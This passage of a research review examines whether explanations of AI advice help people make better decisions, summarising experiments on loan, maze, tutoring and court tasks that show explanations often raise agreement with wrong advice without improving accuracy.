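Bogani and colleagues criticise the sliders in particular. A dealer's card either is a ten or isn't, so it is unclear what setting "ten" to 0.6 should mean to a player. In their own experiments, participants switched a concept on or off with one click. Bogani and colleagues also note that the experiment with clinicians had no comparison group with fixed concepts or with the diagnosis alone, so it cannot separate the effects of the advice, the concepts and the ability to change them.

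Another experiment comes close to isolating the effect of interaction, though its images had no named concepts. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Furby and colleagues, let some participants choose which parts of an image the model should use and gave others fixed predictions. The groups' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, and participants often agreed with the model's predictions whether they were right or wrong.

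Corrections can help a great deal when the user has information that the model can't access. In an experiment by Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), also described by Furby and colleagues, people edited the concepts in a system that recommended documents to them, and the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. The concepts described the users' own interests, which users know best. A loan officer who has just seen proof that a debt has been cleared is in a similar position, at least for that one entry, but someone looking at a photograph of a sparrow has the same evidence as the model.

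### Asking the model questions

People can also explore a model through conversation. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this directly in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asking 306 people to judge the creditworthiness of ten loan applicants from 11 features. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendations were right 70% of the time.

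One group saw the recommendation without an explanation. A second group also had a dashboard with five tools: SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, the path through a decision tree, a chart of one feature's general effect, and a what-if tool. A third group used the same five tools in a conversation, choosing questions with buttons. A fourth group had a version of this conversation that referred to the participant's own reasons, and a fifth could type any question to an assistant running on GPT-4.

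The table includes the average time participants spent on the whole study. The columns for right and wrong advice can be calculated from average accuracy and agreement, because each decision had only two options and 70% of the advice was right.

| Explanation with the advice | Accuracy | Agreement with advice | Right advice followed | Error recovery | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 76% | 30% | 22 |
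| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 86% | 15% | 34 |
| Conversation with buttons | 67% | 89% | 90% | 13% | 52 |
| Conversation about the user's reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 15% | 45 |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 87% | 7% | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.059), and every group did worse than the model alone. All four groups with explanations agreed with the advice significantly more often than the group without them. They followed more of the right recommendations but corrected at most half as many of the wrong ones. With GPT-4, participants caught about one error in fourteen, compared with almost one in three for participants who had no explanation.

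The dashboard and the conversation with buttons offered the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of conversation. Accuracy was 65% with the dashboard and 67% with the conversation, which took 18 minutes longer. Comparing either with the group that had no explanation does not isolate the effect of interaction, because the tools also added information. The dashboard was interactive too, since users could choose what to see and try changes to an application.

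He and colleagues say in their abstract that the conversation helped people understand the model, but their test of that hypothesis found no support for it. They compared the three features that each participant considered most important with the order of the SHAP values. The match was significantly worse with GPT-4 than with any of the other three kinds of explanation. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans, so this comparison was not among their original predictions, but it gives no reason to expect fluent answers to leave people better informed.

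Evidence from other tasks is more favourable to conversation. Truss and colleagues cite the work on TalkToModel as evidence that a conversational system can improve performance on objective tasks. But a person could become better at finding facts about a model without becoming better at judging when to reject its advice, which is the skill the loan experiment tested.

### Starting with the person's own reasons

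The conversation about the user's reasons is a partial test of Miller's evaluative AI. In the study by He and colleagues, participants decided alone and then named the three features that had influenced them most. The assistant showed them how those features affected the model's output. For example, someone who had relied on income could see what the model would predict at other incomes. The researchers expected this to make people compare their reasons with the basis for the model's output and rely on the model more appropriately.

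The guidance made no clear difference. People who received it agreed with the advice slightly less often than people in the ordinary conversation (85% against 89%) and were slightly less accurate (64% against 67%). Both versions used the same five tools, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of the guidance, although the extra messages also told people how their reasons compared with the model's.

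Miller's own proposal withholds the recommendation, whereas everyone in this experiment saw one before the conversation began, so they may already have been looking for reasons to accept it. The decision also had only two options, and evaluative AI has more to offer when there are several. The result is therefore evidence against adding questions about people's reasons to an ordinary recommendation, but the experiment did not test the central idea of evaluative AI.

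### Putting the explanation into words

A written summary isn't interactive, but it might make the numbers in an explanation easier to use. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by summarizing the SHAP values of an electricity forecast in a few bullet points. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and no people took part. The judges saw the SHAP values whether or not they also saw the summary, so the summary mostly put into words what was already there.

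| Judge's task | Right without the text | Right with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how a forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Learn from five earlier weeks, then estimate the error for the next | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a normal forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that a forecast from distorted inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

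In the third task, the texts accompanied only the five earlier weeks. None of the first three differences was significant, but the uncertainty is wide enough that a modest benefit remains possible. The last two rows suggest that the text made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, which is harmless when the forecast is normal but halved their success when the inputs were distorted.

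The researchers also gave the judges a text written for a different week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. Accuracy was between 45% and 48% in all three cases. The judges' confidence seems to have depended more on having a text than on whether the text described the forecast they saw.

These results may not carry over to people, and the error could go in either direction. A language model can easily read a table of SHAP values, so a text that repeats them adds little. A manager who has never seen such a table might gain more from the text. Lukassen and colleagues think the opposite is also plausible, because fluent writing may influence people even more than it influences language models.

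Truss and colleagues studied people's impressions rather than their decisions. In a pre-registered experiment, 128 online participants looked at explanation charts for seven models, once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results.

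The participants made no decisions, and nobody tested what they had understood. People who feel that they understand a SHAP chart may still misread it. The experiment also did not vary how often the predictions were wrong, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

The texts also contained information that the charts did not. The model was prompted to describe each explanation as support for a decision and to mention any known gains in accuracy. For a heatmap of a circuit board, the text included a reported rise in inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% with such heatmaps. A reader who learned this could reasonably trust the system more without understanding the heatmap any better.

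The content of a written explanation may matter more than its fluency. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the rationales that helped people with law-school questions gave arguments about the question itself. A summary of SHAP values instead describes the model, leaving the reader to work out whether the model is right.

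## Why do people follow wrong advice that comes with an explanation, and what helps?

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who received explanations followed more of the model's wrong recommendations than people who did not. Researchers have suggested four reasons for such results. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, they may not read the explanation, or they may find that checking the advice is not worth the effort. The explanation may also contain nothing that would let them check the answer.

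Following advice that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable at the time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two loan applicants with identical files. The model gives both the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, a loan officer who accepts both predictions has overrelied on the model in one case but not the other, although no officer could have told the files apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by whether they follow the model when it is more likely than they are to be right. Experimenters can avoid the problem by using tasks such as mazes, where a careful person can always find the error.

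### A sign of competence

If people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, an empty one should persuade them about as well as a real one. Fok and Weld cite earlier work in which having an explanation raised trust, whatever its quality. In the two experiments with sham explanations described earlier, random highlighting helped people spot fake hotel reviews, probably because they followed the advice more often, but sham reasons barely changed fraud analysts' decisions. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they may have had more reason to defer to the advice.

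Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, give more direct evidence that an explanation can persuade people without informing them. They asked 283 online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw a suggestion from a model that was right 73% of the time, and chose again. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a text.

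The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it.

| Explanation and participants | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

People new to AI deferred to the text explanations almost as often when they should have kept their own answer (73%) as when they should have changed it (77%). This small difference suggests that the text did little to help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The analysis is exploratory, however, and the study tested text and charts in a second round with a different model, so their effects are hard to compare with those of highlighting or of no explanation.

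### Do people read the explanation?

In one of the explanations, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's record and the model's suggestion. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not choose that answer. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden instruction probably understates how attentive people were. It came with the easiest student in the set. Everyone had already chosen the right answer for that student and the model agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that they had designed the test badly. Participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed, which suggests that they read selectively.

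Selective reading saves time, but it leaves mistakes uncorrected when the person and the model share them, because the person sees that the model agrees and moves on. When the model gave the same answer as a participant, the participant abandoned that answer in only 0.68% of cases.

Inattention does not account for the errors people made after a disagreement, because they took longer over these cases and still gave up a right answer for a wrong one a third of the time. Final answers were also less accurate when people took more than 20 seconds (67% right) than when they took under two (75%), although the slower cases may have been harder. Inattention alone cannot explain the loan experiment either, because an explanation that nobody reads should not change how often people agree with the model.

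### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose a right answer is worth b to a person, the model is right with probability a, and checking would correct every error at an average cost in effort of c. Checking is worthwhile if

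(1 − a) × b > c

If the model is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 10 points, checking gains 2 points on average. Someone who would give up 3 points to avoid the effort of checking will accept the advice unchecked. Checking would become worthwhile if an explanation reduced that effort to 1 point or if the reward doubled. If the model were right 95% of the time, checking would gain only half a point, so people would have less reason to look for the remaining errors.

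The researchers tested the argument in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no notable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, although the researchers had also predicted an effect at 25 by 25. Checking a given path is much easier than searching for one in a large maze, but only slightly easier in a small one. The path also improved accuracy in the large mazes, a result the researchers had not set out to test.

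In the other experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A line drawn on the maze, for example, is easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right". Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance. People put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

These experiments are strong evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They provide less evidence about how often a real explanation would make checking this easy, because the simulated model's mistakes were always visible as a broken wall, and a loan file has no obvious equivalent.

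### Can the reader verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and a model together outperform either alone only if it lets the person verify the model's answer. They compare two cases in which a model highlights text to explain its answer. In the first, the model is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, so the reader can verify the answer. In the second, the model is asked whether a film review is positive. It answers yes and highlights the praise at the beginning, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlighted words will probably agree with the wrong answer.

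On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An argument that a model invented after reaching its answer would still help if the reader could check it, but a faithful list of a large model's weights would not, because nobody could use it to check the answer.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations allowed people to verify the advice, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those the advice and the model's confidence may have been enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, so they could easily have counted an explanation as allowing verification because it had worked.

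They also make a prediction that researchers could test on new data. Suppose someone has to decide which of three exits is nearest. Showing the path to the recommended exit should not help much, because another exit may be nearer, but showing the paths to all three should. This might explain why, in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, written reasons about every option helped with LSAT questions while heatmaps did not help with visual puzzles.

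The effort of checking and the possibility of verification explain differences between tasks better than the other two accounts do. If people trusted any explanation, or never read one, the highlighted path should have had the same effect in small and large mazes. The effort and verification accounts overlap, since Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and cite the maze experiments. The two accounts differ most on forecasts. An officer cannot verify today that an applicant will default next year, whatever the reward or effort. The officer can only verify entries in the file, such as a debt the applicant has already cleared.

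However, neither account explains why explanations so often increase agreement with wrong advice. If people can't use an explanation to check the advice, it should affect their decisions only if it makes the advice more persuasive. The results fit best if explanations usually make advice somewhat more persuasive and only sometimes make it easier to check. Persuasion alone would explain why the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions. This remains an inference, because no experiment described here varied the two effects independently.

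### Are experts less easily misled?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Each person judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which includes acknowledging the student's effort. GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers selected cases so that the advice was right 80% of the time. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

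| What people saw | Tutors, advice wrong | Online participants, advice wrong | Tutors, advice right | Online participants, advice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 51.6 | 53.6 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| Model's answer | 66.0 | 75.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| Answer and highlighting | 65.4 | 79.2 | 20.2 | 9.9 |
| Answer and written reasons | 75.0 | 79.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Answer and both | 71.8 | 83.9 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

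The first row covers the same kinds of case without the advice. On their own, people already answered more than half of the cases the model got wrong incorrectly. The advice added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and about 22 to that of the online participants, so the tutors' overreliance rate of 66% overstates how often the advice misled them.

Tutors followed wrong advice less often than online participants did, but they also rejected right advice more often. When shown only the model's answer, tutors were right 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for online participants and 80% for the model alone. Without the model, they also did no better than online participants (69.6% against 71.4%). Their training seems to have made them more sceptical of the advice without making them better at this task. The tutors were 22 years old on average, so the result may not apply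 to people with decades of experience.

Across the two groups, written reasons made people more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. Among tutors, the reasons raised the error rate by 9 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the advice was right. Because 80% of the advice was right, tutors' overall accuracy rose by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. If the model had been right less than about 64% of the time, the same changes would have made tutors less accurate. The reasons also increased tutors' average time per case from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds.

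### Making people decide first

A remedy for overreliance can also make people reject right advice, so it has to correct more errors than it causes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices.

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt quick acceptance of advice, for example by making people choose an answer before they see the advice or wait before they see the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

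Other evidence on deciding first is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite two experiments. Deciding first improved the combined performance of people and a model in one (Green and Chen, 2019) and made people agree with the model less in the other (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022). In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, perhaps because they had better reasons for it or because they had become attached to an answer they had worked for.

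Deciding before seeing the advice also takes more time, because people must decide every case twice. It gives people a view of their own to compare with the advice, but no new way to check which is right. It should therefore be more useful to an officer who has information the model lacks than to someone who sees the same evidence as the model but is less skilled at judging it.

### Probabilities, feedback and training

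Showing the model's probability for each option takes up little of the user's time. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people corrected more of the model's errors if they saw probabilities, but they also followed less of its right advice and were no more accurate overall. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance. Probabilities can also mislead users if the model is often wrong when it reports a high probability.

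Feedback on outcomes could teach people when to distrust a model. Berger and colleagues found better results in studies that combined explanations with feedback, though other differences between the studies might be responsible. A bank that cannot wait years to see whether loans are repaid could let officers practise on loans that have already ended. This would take working time, and the cases would include only applicants the bank had approved.

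Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all their participants practice with immediate feedback, because people in pilot tests had behaved erratically without it. They did not compare trained and untrained groups, so the benefit of the practice is unknown. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI followed wrong advice less often than others after a disagreement (32% against 40%), but they also followed right advice slightly less often (47% against 51%). Experience was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused these differences. If general training has a similar effect, it may mostly make people more sceptical.

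A warning about a particular fault may be more useful. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's calculation no longer did clearly worse than people who didn't once they were told that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. But a developer can write such a warning only for faults that someone already knows about.

### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

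A company can easily measure whether explanations make people trust its system or accept its advice, but neither result shows whether people make better decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes two studies of predictive policing. In the first, one kind of explanation raised people's trust more than the others did, but no explanation in either study made their trust more appropriate.

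Overall agreement with a model also can't show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong, because it counts agreement with both. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested whether explanations about fairness reduced automation bias in parole decisions. Participants agreed with the model 58.9% of the time without these explanations and 56.6% with them, which was not a significant difference.

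Acceptance is even harder to interpret when it comes from the people a decision affects. UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. Average confidence that the process was reliable was 4.22 on a seven-point scale with an explanation, compared with 2.82 without one.

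The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. According to the release, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. That benefits someone who has lost a case fairly.

But courts also find their mistakes through appeals. A general description of how an AI system works does little to help a litigant find an error in a particular ruling, yet it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the reasons for the recommendation did. In earlier experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered human judges fairer than AI mainly because they expected more accurate outcomes and more thorough consideration from them. An explanation could raise those expectations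 of AI without making its rulings more accurate. The release reports no comparison between sound and faulty rulings, so it is unclear whether the explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or justified ones.
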